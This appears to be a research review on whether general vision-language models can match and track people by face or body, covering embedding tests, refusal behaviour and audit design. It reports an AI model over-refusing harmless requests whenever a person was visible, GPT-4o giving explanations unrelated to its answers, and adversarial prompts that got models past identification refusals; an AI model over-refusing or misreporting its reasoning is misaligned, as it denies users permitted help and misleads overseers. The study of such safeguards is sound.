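### Deleting directions from the embedding

In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) did test their method against a new classifier, though only for faces. They work at the identity-verification company Persona, and the method is meant for businesses that want to spot reused or doctored pictures without performing face recognition.

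They took 20 portraits of each of 320 people and averaged each person's embeddings. Averaging should cancel out much of the variation in pose, lighting and background, so the differences between the averages should mostly reflect who the people are. The program finds the directions in which the averages differ most and deletes them from every embedding.

With three-number embeddings, one person's average might be (5, 3, 1) and another's (1, 3, 1). They differ only in the first number. Setting that number to zero gives (0, 3, 1) for both, and the averages no longer distinguish them. In general, the treated embedding is

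z′ = (I − UUᵀ) z

rescaled to length 1. The columns of U are the deleted directions, and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. For CLIP, George and colleagues deleted 192 of 512 directions, yet a simple classifier that compares an ImageNet picture with its nearest neighbours kept 98.3% of its accuracy. LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept from embeddings, kept 98.5%.

They then trained new verifiers on the treated embeddings and tested them on 80 other people. The table gives CLIP's true match rate at a target false match rate of 0.01%. The ranges cover training with 1, 4 or 16 pictures per person.

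| Faces and verifier | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 16.4–19.8 | 11.9–15.4 |
| VGGFace2, linear | 3.5–14.1 | 0.1–2.7 |
| CelebA, small neural network | 18.3–26.9 | 0.5–1.8 |

ArcFace, a specialised face recogniser, scored about 94% on the CelebA faces, so CLIP was weak at recognising faces even before treatment. After treatment, a linear verifier still accepted at least 11.9% of genuine CelebA pairs, while guessing would accept 0.01% at this threshold. That is far above the near-chance linear access to identity reported in the abstract.

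The figures are also uncertain. For one setting, the paper reports a drop from 19.8% to 13.0% in one table and from 7.3% to 3.5% in another. The CelebA test has only about 6,400 impostor pairs, so a false match rate of 0.01% would mean fewer than one false match. On the treated CelebA embeddings, the neural network did much worse than the linear verifier, although it could in principle learn to do the same thing. Its low scores may therefore reflect poor training more than missing information.

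In one of the paper's side experiments, George and colleagues compared a portrait with another photograph of the same person in a different setting, and with a copy of the portrait that had somebody else's face swapped in. Before treatment, the general encoders rated the copy, which had an identical background, as more similar to the portrait. After treatment, their ratings shifted towards the photograph of the same person. The deleted directions probably carried information about backgrounds as well as faces. This is a further problem, because an embedding with less background information may make people easier to match.

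Like index exclusion, the deletion happens outside the encoder. It could protect embeddings that a company stores or shares, but anyone who has the encoder can skip it.

### Retraining a treated model

Untreated general models readily learn to recognise faces. According to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), CLIP and DINOv2 perform competitively at face identification after fine-tuning, even with limited data. It seems that no published method has been shown to stop a treated model from relearning re-ID through fine-tuning. Work on unlearning in re-ID often has a different aim. For example, the method in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) removes chosen people's data and deliberately preserves the ability to match everyone else.

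Researchers could run the missing experiment simply by fine-tuning the confusion-loss model, the original CLIP and an untrained network on the same small sets of pictures labelled by person, and counting how many pictures each needs to reach a given mAP on Market-1501. If the confusion-loss model needed about as many as the untrained network, the confusion loss would have removed most of what makes re-ID easy to learn. If it matched the original CLIP after a few hundred pictures, the confusion loss would only have hidden the ability.

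Even a treatment that passed this test would offer limited protection. CLIP's parameters are public, so somebody determined to match people can start from the original model. Removal can protect people from an operator who has only the treated model, or from one who would use re-ID if it came with the software but wouldn't bother to build it.

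## Do a model's answers show what it can do?

Much of the evidence that general training produces re-ID ability comes from comparing embeddings, whereas studies that find general models too weak for re-ID have often relied on asking them questions. For at least one model, the two methods give opposite results on the same set of faces.

### Comparing face embeddings

Sony and colleagues tested 41 general models without fine-tuning. For face verification, they passed both pictures through each model's image encoder and computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The table gives the true match rate at a 1% false match rate, so guessing would score 1%. OpenCLIP is a public remake of CLIP, and BLIP-2 is another model trained on captioned pictures. The last two columns come from AgeDB and show the number of years between the two pictures.

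| Encoder | LFW | Frontal with profile (CFP) | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 | 96.8 | 64.7 | 58.2 | 20.8 |
| BLIP-2 (3.7 billion parameters) | 96.3 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 16.4 |
| CLIP-L-14-336 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 64.4 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.7 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 21.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.5 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 31.3 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 1.4 |

OpenCLIP-H-14 accepted 96.77% of genuine pairs on LFW but only 20.83% of those taken 30 years apart. At this threshold it would be right about 60% of the time on the 30-year test, where Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's specialised network was right 98.28% of the time. These encoders evidently capture how a person looks in a given period of life much better than the features that stay the same over decades. That may be enough to match recent photographs, but not to match a suspect to an old passport picture.

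Sony and colleagues credit the best results to training with language, but captions alone don't explain the ability. The encoders trained only on images did poorly, and so did ALIGN, which scored 50.7% on LFW even though it was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures with a contrastive method like CLIP's.

The size of the language model does not affect these scores either. Four versions of BLIP-2, ranging from 3.7 to 12.2 billion parameters, scored within 0.1 points of one another on LFW, presumably because they share an encoder. A fifth version, apparently fine-tuned on captions of everyday scenes, scored 90.4%. On CPLFW, where poses differ, it scored 26.9%, compared with 43.0% for the most similar version. So fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can change how well a model matches faces, and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

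### Asking the same models

LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores are almost identical to CLIP's because it uses CLIP as its encoder. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, accuracy is the average of the share of genuine pairs accepted and the share of impostors rejected. For LLaVA's encoder on LFW, this is

(91.73 + 99)/2 = 95.4%

When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked the same model whether two LFW pictures showed the same person, it was right 50.00% of the time, the score it would get by always giving the same answer. The encoder supplied enough information to get about 95% of pairs right, but none of that information affected the answers. A likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5's training gave it little practice at comparing images.

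InternVL3-38B seems to show the reverse. Its encoder accepted 47.50% of genuine pairs, which means an accuracy of about 73% at that threshold, but the model's answers were correct 90.10% of the time.

However, 73% understates what the encoder can do. The 1% threshold is strict, and a looser one would accept many more genuine pairs in exchange for a few more impostors. If the similarity scores of genuine and impostor pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, we can estimate the accuracy at the best threshold:

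d = z(0.99) + z(true match rate)

best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, z is the inverse of Φ, and d is the distance between the two curves' centres, in standard deviations. For InternVL3-38B on LFW, d = 2.33 − 0.06 ≈ 2.26, and the best accuracy is Φ(1.13), or 87%. The table gives the same estimate for the other sets.

| Test set | Encoder at the 1% threshold (%) | Encoder at its best threshold, estimated (%) | Asked (%) |
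|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 73 | 87 | 90 |
| CFP, both frontal | 65 | 82 | 84 |
| CFP, frontal with profile | 60 | 78 | 73 |
| CPLFW | 53 | 67 | 71 |
| AgeDB, 30 years apart | 50 | 55 | 56 |

On this estimate, most of the InternVL contrast disappears. InternVL's answers were slightly better than its embeddings on four sets and worse on the fifth. The LLaVA contrast gets larger, because the same formula puts LLaVA's encoder at 97% on LFW.

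The two papers may also have cropped the pictures differently. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used ready-made crops from a face-recognition project, while Sony and colleagues don't say which crops they used. A comparison within one paper would be better. Sony and colleagues mention also testing InternVL3 and DeepSeek-VL2 in chat, but they give no results from those tests.

### What cosine similarity can miss

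Embeddings can contain more information than a direct comparison reveals, and there is better evidence for this than InternVL's answers. Suppose an encoder produced two numbers per picture, the first depending on the lighting and the second on the person. A woman indoors has the embedding (10, 1), the same woman outdoors (−10, 1), and a man indoors (10, −1). The woman's indoor picture has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the man's picture and −0.98 to her own outdoor picture. A search by cosine similarity would therefore match her to the man, while a program that compared only the second number would match her two pictures correctly.

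Sony and colleagues' other experiments suggest that something similar happens in real encoders. They trained simple classifiers to recognise gender and ethnicity from the embeddings, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. With logistic regression, accuracy was 99.8% for gender and 93.8% for ethnicity on InternVL3-38B's embeddings, and 99.9% and 93.6% on CLIP-L-14-336's, although CLIP's true match rate on LFW was nearly twice as high. These results show that InternVL's embeddings contain detailed information about faces that cosine similarity uses badly, as Cvejic and colleagues' results with SigLIP 2 showed for objects. They don't show that InternVL's embeddings could match people as well as CLIP's, because gender and ethnicity are much coarser than identity, and Sony and colleagues didn't train a classifier for identity.

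A chat model can in principle use such information, because its language model can give some features more weight than others. It also usually receives an embedding for each patch of the picture rather than one for the whole. A high score on either test is therefore good evidence of ability, but neither test sets an upper limit on what a model can do, since a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring the ability out.

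### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

A chat model computes a probability for each possible next word before it prints anything. Donida Labati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vision-Language Models Biometric Capabilities via Sequence-Based Predictions*, used these probabilities instead of the printed answer. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models two faces and a question, then computed a score for each candidate answer y:

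S(y) = (1/T) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | images, question, earlier parts of the answer)

The answer consists of T pieces of text, t₁ to t_T, including an end marker. The program then converts the scores for "Yes" and "No" into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose that two photographs of one woman give S(Yes) = −1.2 and S(No) = −0.6. The probability of "Yes" is

exp(−1.2) / [exp(−1.2) + exp(−0.6)] = 0.35

so the model would normally print "No". If pictures of different people give probabilities of around 0.10, a threshold of 0.2 separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, even though the printed answer is always "No". Applying this method to LLaVA-1.5 would show whether its fixed answers hide a difference of this kind.

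The table compares accuracy on LFW under this method with the same models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.3 | 96.0 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy rose with size when it was measured from the models' probabilities. Some of the earlier findings that larger models are no better at faces may therefore reflect how the models answer rather than how well they compare faces. However, the gains are partly due to other changes. The questions were worded differently, and Donida Labati and colleagues calculated accuracy at a threshold based on the test pairs themselves.

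Scores based on probabilities are also finer than similarity ratings from 0 to 100 given by the model. When Öztürk and colleagues asked models for such ratings, only four gave scores varied enough to set a threshold at a 0.1% false match rate. However, the probability method requires access to the probabilities, which a provider may not offer.

### Refusals

Some models refuse to compare people at all. A refusal shows that the provider has trained the model not to answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could make the comparison.

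OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety tests, covers GPT-4V's responses to requests to identify people separately from its ability to do so. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V, its first widely available chat model that accepted images, to refuse when a user asked who somebody was or whether two pictures showed the same person. It tested requests to identify celebrities, politicians and private individuals, using photographs of employees for the last group. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. An appendix charts how well the model could find a person among one or more pictures from a reference image, and how well it could name prominent people. OpenAI therefore knew that the 0% accuracy did not mean the model was unable to identify people. Donida Labati and colleagues cite an earlier test by other researchers in which GPT-4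 was right on 93.5% of LFW pairs.

OpenAI presented the restriction as a compromise. Blind and partially sighted people who tested the model wanted to know what the people around them looked like. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, the software had stopped describing people and blurred their faces before the release. OpenAI then worked on allowing descriptions without names, and said it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people too.

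OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports tests of such refusals. On plain requests to identify someone, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored 1.00, which appears to mean that they refused every time. On adversarial requests, designed to get round the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. On that reading, o1 failed to refuse nearly a quarter of the adversarial requests.

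It is harder to tell how current models behave. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no separate refusal rate for identifying people. It reuses image tests introduced with ChatGPT agent, and the *ChatGPT agent* card lists their categories as hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning and self-harm.

Refusals also vary between providers. In Hambarde and colleagues' re-identification test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused until they received a longer prompt, while Google's apparently answered from the start.

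Written rules don't always match what the models do. OpenAI's current usage policies restrict face databases and live identification but don't specifically mention comparing two photographs, which GPT-4V was trained to refuse. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, once had a broader rule in its terms that barred every customer from using the service to identify or verify people from their faces, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that GPT-4o refused even harmless requests whenever part of a person was visible. That is only one user's experience, but if it is common, a refusal may not show that the model understood the request correctly.

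### How benchmarks count a refusal

A refusal can lower a model's score, not count towards it or raise it. Li and colleagues count refusals as errors on MMReID-Bench, so a capable model that often refuses scores poorly. Öztürk and colleagues excluded any comparison for which a model gave no valid score, leaving between 7,200 and 9,990 of the 10,000 comparisons, depending on the model. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success in its safety tests.

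The way refusals are scored can matter more than the differences between models. Suppose a model refuses 280 of 1,000 pairs and gets 648 of the other 720 right. Its accuracy is 64.8% if refusals count as errors, 90% if they are left out, and about 79% if each is replaced with a coin toss. A safety test that counted only refusals would give it 28%. Leaving refusals out comes closest to measuring ability, but it can still mislead if the model refuses more often on certain kinds of picture.

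Scoring the probabilities a model assigns to "Yes" and "No" avoids missing answers, because the program supplies both candidates. But refusal training can also change those probabilities, so scoring them may not undo its effect.

### Designing an audit

An audit should run several tests on the same people and crops. Suppose 1,000 people who are not public figures agree to supply two photographs each, taken on different days. Comparing every first photograph with every second one gives 1,000 genuine pairs and 999,000 impostor pairs. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the auditor would expect about 100 false matches, enough to measure the rate reasonably well.

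Comparing embeddings is the test that takes the least work. It needs only 2,000 embeddings, but the auditor should take them from several points in the model. In Sony and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.7% on LFW with embeddings of 1,024 numbers, while the newer LLaVA-1.6 scored only 35.4% with embeddings of 4,096. The longer embeddings may come from a later stage, after the projector, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about the encoder.

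Next, the auditor shows the chat model each pair, trying several wordings and both orders of the pictures, and uses the model's probabilities where they are available. At the speed Li and Gong measured for a small chat model, a million comparisons would take about 19 hours on one graphics processor. The auditor counts refusals separately, with one rate for plain requests and another for prompts designed to overcome refusals.

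A small classifier trained on the model's embeddings then tests for information that neither method revealed. The classifier should be trained on pairs of people who are not in the test, because it may otherwise memorise the people it is tested on. Training the same classifier on embeddings from an untrained network provides a baseline. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 people in the training set would show how many labelled examples someone needs to use the information.

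Light fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself, but existing results give only a rough idea of what to expect. In tests by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, FaceLLM-8B, a fine-tuned version of InternVL3, averaged 73.99% over six face sets, compared with 72.10% for InternVL3-8B. FaceLLM-8B was fine-tuned for face understanding in general, so this result may not show how quickly the model could learn to compare identities. The audit should fine-tune on labelled pairs and give an untrained network the same examples.

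For whole-body re-ID, the auditor would use pictures from different cameras and report mAP on a full gallery, but the four tests would stay the same.

### What would settle the question

If a model matches photos of strangers well at a 0.01% false match rate, using either cosine similarity or answer probabilities, it has gained that ability from its general training. This is true even if the model answers "No" every time or refuses to answer. Whether the ability is strong enough to matter depends on how close the model's performance comes to that of a specialised model that was not trained on pictures from the same source.

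Concluding that a model is too weak would require poor results on all four tests. In particular, the model should need about as many labelled people as the untrained network to learn the task. Poor answers alone can't establish that a model is too weak, as LLaVA shows.

A model may also do badly at first but learn re-ID from labelled images of a few hundred people. In that case, its general training has supplied most of what re-ID requires. An ordinary chat customer can't use that ability, but someone who has the model's parameters can, with a little work. Both views would then be right, but for different users.

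Anyone with suitable data can run this audit on an open model. With a closed model, an outsider may see only the printed answers. OpenAI's policies allow benchmarking but forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, which might rule out a prompt like the one Hambarde and colleagues used. Only the provider, or someone it invites, could then run the full audit.

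## Does the model match the person, the clothes or a famous face?

A high score in an audit would not show whether the model had matched a person's face, clothes or background, or had learned their name from captioned pictures on the web. The answer determines whom the model can track and for how long. A model that matches clothes loses track of anyone who changes them, and one that can recognize only celebrities can't find an ordinary passer-by.

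Asking a chat model for its reasons doesn't settle the question, because the features it lists may have little to do with its answer. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of faces from LFW, half of which the specialised network AdaFace had got wrong. When they asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person, GPT-4o was right every time. When they told it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain why, it was right on only 16 of AdaFace's 100 mistakes. Its explanations of false matches cited the spacing of the eyes and the shape of the nose. A better method is to remove the face, the clothes or the background from the pictures and see how far the score falls.

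### Clothing

On CUHK03, Nguyen and colleagues' object-trained CLIP scored three-quarters as high when it compared only upper clothing as when it compared whole figures. With only bags, it scored more than half as high. The researchers had cut out the background, so the background can't have helped.

These figures show that clothes are enough for much of the matching, though the model may also use other cues. The two partial scores add up to more than the whole, so the cues must overlap. The bag searches presumably covered only people with a visible bag, which would make them easier because the gallery was smaller.

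The opposite experiment keeps the clothes and hides the face. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues blurred the faces in five re-ID datasets, including Market-1501 and CUHK03, and tested six specialised models on them. The average mAP fell from 58.07 to 56.68. When they also trained the models on blurred pictures, it recovered to 57.44. Their face detector missed about a tenth of the faces in Market-1501, too few to explain why the drop was so small.

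There was often little to blur. In VIPeR, an older set of low-resolution pictures, the detector at its normal setting found a face in only 5.7% of the images from one camera. Many of the people have their backs or sides to the camera. The blurring result therefore applies to distant surveillance footage and is very weak evidence about portraits. It also comes from specialised models, and a general model might rely more on faces.

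Scores fall when people change clothes, as they should if clothes supply most of the information. GPT-4.1's error rate on MMReID-Bench nearly tripled when people had changed clothes. On CHIRLA, the system that used Qwen3.6-27B was also right far less often across different days than within a session. Lighting and haircuts can also change between days, so clothes may not account for the whole drop. Both systems still did far better than guessing, which means the models were also using something other than clothes, such as hair, build or the face.

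### What surrounds the face

Clothing matters less in face verification because the pictures show little of it, though they may still show a collar, a hairstyle or a stage. Sony and colleagues measured the effect of these surroundings by cropping LFW's pictures to three sizes. The crops range from 112 pixels across, which shows little besides the face, to 250 pixels, which also includes the ears, hair, shoulders and background.

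Comparing every picture with every other gave 242,257 genuine pairs and about 87 million impostor pairs. Having so many impostor pairs allows a much stricter threshold than LFW's standard test does. The table gives the true match rate at a 0.01% false match rate.

| Model | 112 pixels | 160 pixels | 250 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 | 65.0 | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| CLIP-L-14-336 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
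| BLIP-2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 41.9 |
| ArcFace (specialised) | 98.9 | 99.1 | 32.9 |
| AdaFace (specialised) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 77.3 |

Context helped both CLIP models, but most of their success didn't depend on it. With the tightest crop, CLIP kept 90% of its full-picture score and OpenCLIP kept 79%. BLIP-2 did a little better with a slightly wider crop, but then its score fell by half on the full picture.

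The gain from wider crops is ambiguous because they add the person's hair and ears along with clothing and background. LFW's pictures come from the web, where two photographs of a politician may well show the same press conference. Replacing only the background with plain grey would separate its effect from that of the other cues.

The sharp drop in the specialised networks' scores on full pictures probably has a different cause. These networks were trained on faces that fill the frame. If the program shrinks a whole picture to their input size, the face becomes much smaller than any in their training data. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that backgrounds interfere with their face recognition.

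Backgrounds can matter far more when the subject isn't a face, as Cvejic and colleagues' test with look-alike objects showed.

### Naming celebrities

LFW, CFP and AgeDB show many public figures, so a general model may have been trained on photographs of these people, or even these same photographs, captioned with their names.

CLIP has learned to identify some celebrities. Given 1,000 names to choose from, it picked the right one more than 400 times as often as random guessing would. Radford and colleagues noted that this was not competitive with commercial software such as Google's Celebrity Recognition, but CLIP had no training for the task beyond the captions paired with its training images.

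*Does CLIP Know My Face?* tested where this ability comes from. The researchers added named pictures of 100 actors to 2.8 million captioned pictures, left out another 100 actors, and trained CLIP-style models on the result. To test whether a model could identify an actor, they gave it up to 30 photographs of the actor and a list of 1,000 possible names, in 21 different phrasings. They counted the actor as identified if, for at least one phrasing, the name the model chose most often across the photographs was correct.

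With 75 training pictures per actor, this test recognised more than 95% of the actors whose pictures had been added to the training data and fewer than 1.8% of those whose pictures had been left out. With ten pictures each, it recognised about two-thirds. For one of the models, it still recognised 24.9% with a single picture each among 2.8 million.

To name a person, a model therefore has to have learned a link between the face and the name. The actors left out had faces just as clear as the others, but no caption had linked those faces to their names, so the models couldn't learn who they were. Matching two pictures of a stranger doesn't need such a link, so a model can do it well even if it can't name anyone.

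### How fame could raise a matching score

Memory may still help with matching. CLIP's training makes a picture's embedding similar to that of its caption. If two photographs of an actor both have captions with her name, training pulls both towards nearly the same text, and so towards each other. If each photograph has a similarity of c to the same text, their similarity to each other is at least

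2c² − 1

For c = 0.9, this gives 0.62. Similarities between pictures and captions in CLIP are usually much lower than 0.9, and for c = 0.3 the formula gives no useful guarantee. So the pull is only a tendency, and it doesn't exist for strangers, because no caption names them.

Researchers could use the public models from *Does CLIP Know My Face?* to measure this effect. They would compare how well each model matches two photographs of the same actor, for actors whose named photographs were in its training data and for actors whose weren't. Any difference would be due to fame. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

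In the meantime, Sony and colleagues' results on other datasets give a rough idea. The table shows true match rates at a 0.01% false match rate for single, tightly cropped pictures. The second dataset samples 50,000 people from WebFace42M, a huge web collection whose subjects are presumably less famous on average than LFW's. The third, IJB-S, has 202 people, apparently volunteers photographed for surveillance research.

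| Model | LFW | WebFace42M sample | IJB-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L-14-336 | 63.5 | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 78.9 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| ArcFace (specialised) | 98.9 | 98.7 | 92.5 |

CLIP lost more than half its score outside LFW, while ArcFace lost very little. We would expect this if fame had raised CLIP's score on LFW, though LFW's pairs may simply be easier for a weak model. The fame explanation fits BLIP-2 less well, because BLIP-2 did better on the volunteers than on the web collection. Fame is not necessary for matching, since CLIP and BLIP-2 both accepted thousands of times as many genuine pairs on IJB-S as guessing would.

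Chat models can also match some of these volunteers. Sony and colleagues picked 2,000 genuine pairs that AdaFace had scored low and 2,000 impostor pairs that it had scored high. GPT-4o was right on 74.45% of them, or 78.80% excluding the 221 pairs it refused to score. Grok-4 was right on 58.60%, but it accepted about three-quarters of the impostors. AdaFace was right on 41.98%, but the comparison is unfair to it because the researchers chose pairs it had scored badly.

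Fame does not guarantee a good score either. The chat models that Öztürk and colleagues tested did badly on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, which also consists of celebrity faces.

### Irises and foreheads

Infrared close-ups of irises have no connection with fame, because nobody posts them with the owner's name. In their earlier benchmark, Sony and colleagues tested general encoders on two laboratory collections of these pictures. The Delhi set has 2,240 pictures of 224 people, and they used 5,237 pictures of 293 people from the Notre Dame set. The table gives the true match rate at a 1% false match rate, with the same models' scores on LFW for comparison. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2 and learned from pictures without captions.

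| Encoder | Irises, Delhi | Irises, Notre Dame | Faces, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 97.6 | 42.1 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 92.9 | 35.6 | 67.7 |
| Segment Anything (base) | 81.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| CLIP-L-14-336 | 63.6 | 14.8 | 91.7 |
| BLIP-2 (3.9 billion parameters) | 30.2 | 4.1 | 96.2 |

DINO was trained without names, so it can't have memorized any. Its score on the Delhi set shows that general visual training can produce embeddings that separate individuals.

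This doesn't rule out memorization as a reason for CLIP's face scores, however. The models that are best at matching irises tend to be poor at faces, and BLIP-2, the best of the five at faces, is the worst at irises. Matching irises depends on fine texture, and DINO's skill at that evidently doesn't carry over to faces. CLIP's own iris result is better evidence. It accepted 63.6% of the genuine Delhi pairs, so it can tell some individuals apart without having memorized them, but far less reliably than it matches celebrities.

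Chat models have had less success with irises. In *ChatGPT Meets Iris Biometrics* (2024), ChatGPT-4 gave two difficult genuine pairs a similarity of 95.67%, but it also gave an impostor pair 95.00% and called it a match. It was much better at matching an eye to a photograph of a face when the candidates had clearly different eye colours, but millions of people share an eye colour, so that cue is not enough to identify someone.

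Forehead creases provide another test without famous faces. For *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) cropped pictures of people in masks to the forehead, converted them to greyscale and asked three chat models to compare the pattern, spacing and direction of the creases. The equal error rate was 18.22% for GPT-4o, 24.89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.11% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was about 24% for CLIP and DINOv2, which were tested only by comparing their embeddings, and 8.63% for the researchers' own specialised model.

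All five general models did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they got some information about identity from a strip of skin. The sample was small, with only 50 genuine pairs and 450 impostor pairs. GPT-4o's rate corresponds to about nine missed genuine pairs out of 50, so its true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 31%. The ranking of the chat models is therefore uncertain.

Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned several networks on 4,964 forehead pictures of 247 people and tested them on 295 other people. After fine-tuning, DINOv2's equal error rate was 8.83% and CLIP's was 10.72%, close to the specialised model's 8.30%. EdgeFace, a network trained to recognise whole faces, had a rate of 26.89% on the same test before any training on foreheads. Without forehead training, the face specialist seems to have had no advantage over the general encoders, although the untuned encoders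 were run only on the smaller test.

### Pictures from the same sitting

Capture conditions could also explain the laboratory results. When an iris camera takes several pictures of someone in a row, the eyelid position, focus, lamp reflections and pupil width may hardly change, but all of them may be different for the next person. A model could then match pictures by these conditions instead of by the iris.

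Segment Anything's scores make this plausible. It was trained to outline objects and barely distinguishes faces, yet it accepted 81.9% of genuine iris pairs on the Delhi set. On the Notre Dame set it accepted 10.4%, and every other model also did much worse there than on the Delhi set. The Notre Dame pictures come from a collection apparently made over 2004 and 2005, so the genuine pairs probably often show the same eye on different days. The two sets were also taken with different cameras, so the time between pictures may not be the only reason for the gap.

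Cropping the pictures to the iris removes the eyelids and lashes. This hardly changed DINO's score on the Delhi set, which fell from 97.6% to 96.7%, and raised its score on the Notre Dame set from 42.1% to 51.7%, so DINO was not relying on the surrounding skin. One version of DeepSeek-VL did rely on it, as its score on the Delhi set fell from 89.6% to 47.9%. However, cropping doesn't change the focus, the reflections or the pupil, so even DINO's result may partly depend on which pictures were taken in the same session.

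The same problem affects the faces in IJB-S, which has about seven still pictures per person, probably taken in the same session. It may also affect the forehead images. Sharma and colleagues mention earlier work that matched creases across two sessions, but they don't say how many of their 50 genuine pairs came from different sessions.

Capture conditions also greatly affect how accurately people match faces. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites two tests in which untrained volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person. They were right 89.9% of the time on the Glasgow Face Matching Test and 66% of the time on the Kent test. According to *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport*, the two photographs in a genuine Glasgow pair are taken about 15 minutes apart, while those in a Kent pair are taken on different days and vary more in pose, lighting and expression.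 A model that scored 90% on pictures from a single sitting might similarly do much worse on pictures taken a week later.

### A test that would decide

Testing whether a model matches the person rather than the clothes or a famous face requires unfamiliar people, changed clothes, neutral backgrounds and photographs taken weeks apart. For example, 200 volunteers who aren't public figures could sit for photographs twice, a month apart, in front of a plain grey wall. For each person, the model would get a query picture from the first visit and two candidates from the second: the same person in different clothes, and somebody of similar age and build wearing the clothes from the query picture.

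A model that matches people will choose the right candidate, while one that matches clothes will choose the wrong candidate nearly every time. Guessing gives 50%, and with 200 people a score of 60% or more would be unlikely to occur by chance. Repeating the test with the heads hidden, and then with only the faces visible, would show which part of the person the model recognises. Repeating it with celebrities would show how much fame raises the score.

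No published test of a general model seems to meet all four conditions. The closest for faces is Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' test on MCXFace, which contains 51 research subjects photographed in three sessions under varied lighting. Each pair combined a colour photograph with a near-infrared one, so the model couldn't just match shirt or hair colour. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 85.7% of same-person pairs at a 1% false match rate.

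The researchers drew the genuine pairs at random, so in perhaps a third of them both images came from the same session. Even if the model accepted all of those, it must have accepted about 79% of the pairs from different sessions to reach 85.7% overall. This is good evidence that a general model can match strangers' faces across sessions. However, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues don't report how far apart the sessions were or whether the subjects had changed clothes. The model also did far worse on the larger CASIA set, which has 725 people and several sessions.

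The CHIRLA test comes closest to answering this question for whole figures. Qwen3.6-27B improved the results even across days, so it must have recognised something that stays the same when people change clothes. But it only reordered a shortlist from a specialised model, and all the pictures came from the same office. Giving it the whole gallery, with the background removed, would test the general model on its own.

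## Can a general model follow someone through video and across places?

Matching starts from two pictures that somebody has already chosen. Tracking has to find the person in every frame, link them to the right person in the frame before, and find them again after a bus or another pedestrian has hidden them. When two similar people cross, the tracker may continue with the wrong one, an error called an identity switch. This can happen without any visible sign, because every later position is accurate for the person now being followed.

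### How errors add up

Suppose a woman walks past 21 cameras, which makes 20 handovers from one camera to the next. If each handover is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole trail of n handovers is correct is pⁿ. For p = 0.98 this gives

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

so a third of such trails contain at least one mistake. At 99% per handover, 82% of the trails are correct, and getting 90% of them right would take about 99.5%. GPT-4.1's 92.3% on choosing among four pictures, if it held at every handover, would leave 67% of trails intact after only five handovers and 20% after 20.

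Real errors aren't independent, because distinctive people are easier to find again at every camera. The operator can also compare each new sighting with the original picture instead of the latest sighting. A mistake at one camera then doesn't carry over to the next, and 98% accuracy gives an average of 19.6 correct sightings out of 20. But the original picture goes out of date once the woman takes off her coat, whereas comparing with the latest sighting can still work if a camera records the change.

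### General models on identity in video

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether chat models that accept video can keep track of which person or object is which. Neither involves following a stranger from one camera to another.

*Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEMO-Bench, which has 977 questions about 88 videos. The videos average about three minutes and include sport, surveillance footage and scenes filmed with wearable cameras. The targets are people and objects, such as players, students, suitcases and cakes. Annotators wrote down what each target was doing at chosen moments and linked its appearances by hand. A language model then turned these facts into questions. One question is whether the player in the red shirt, number 66, passes the ball to number 27 before they score. Each question comes with simpler ones about the facts behind it, such as whether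 number 66 wears a red shirt.

The consistency score measures how many of these simpler questions a model also gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% on questions about identity, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1%. Both did better on the other three kinds of question, about interactions, changes of state and sequences of actions.

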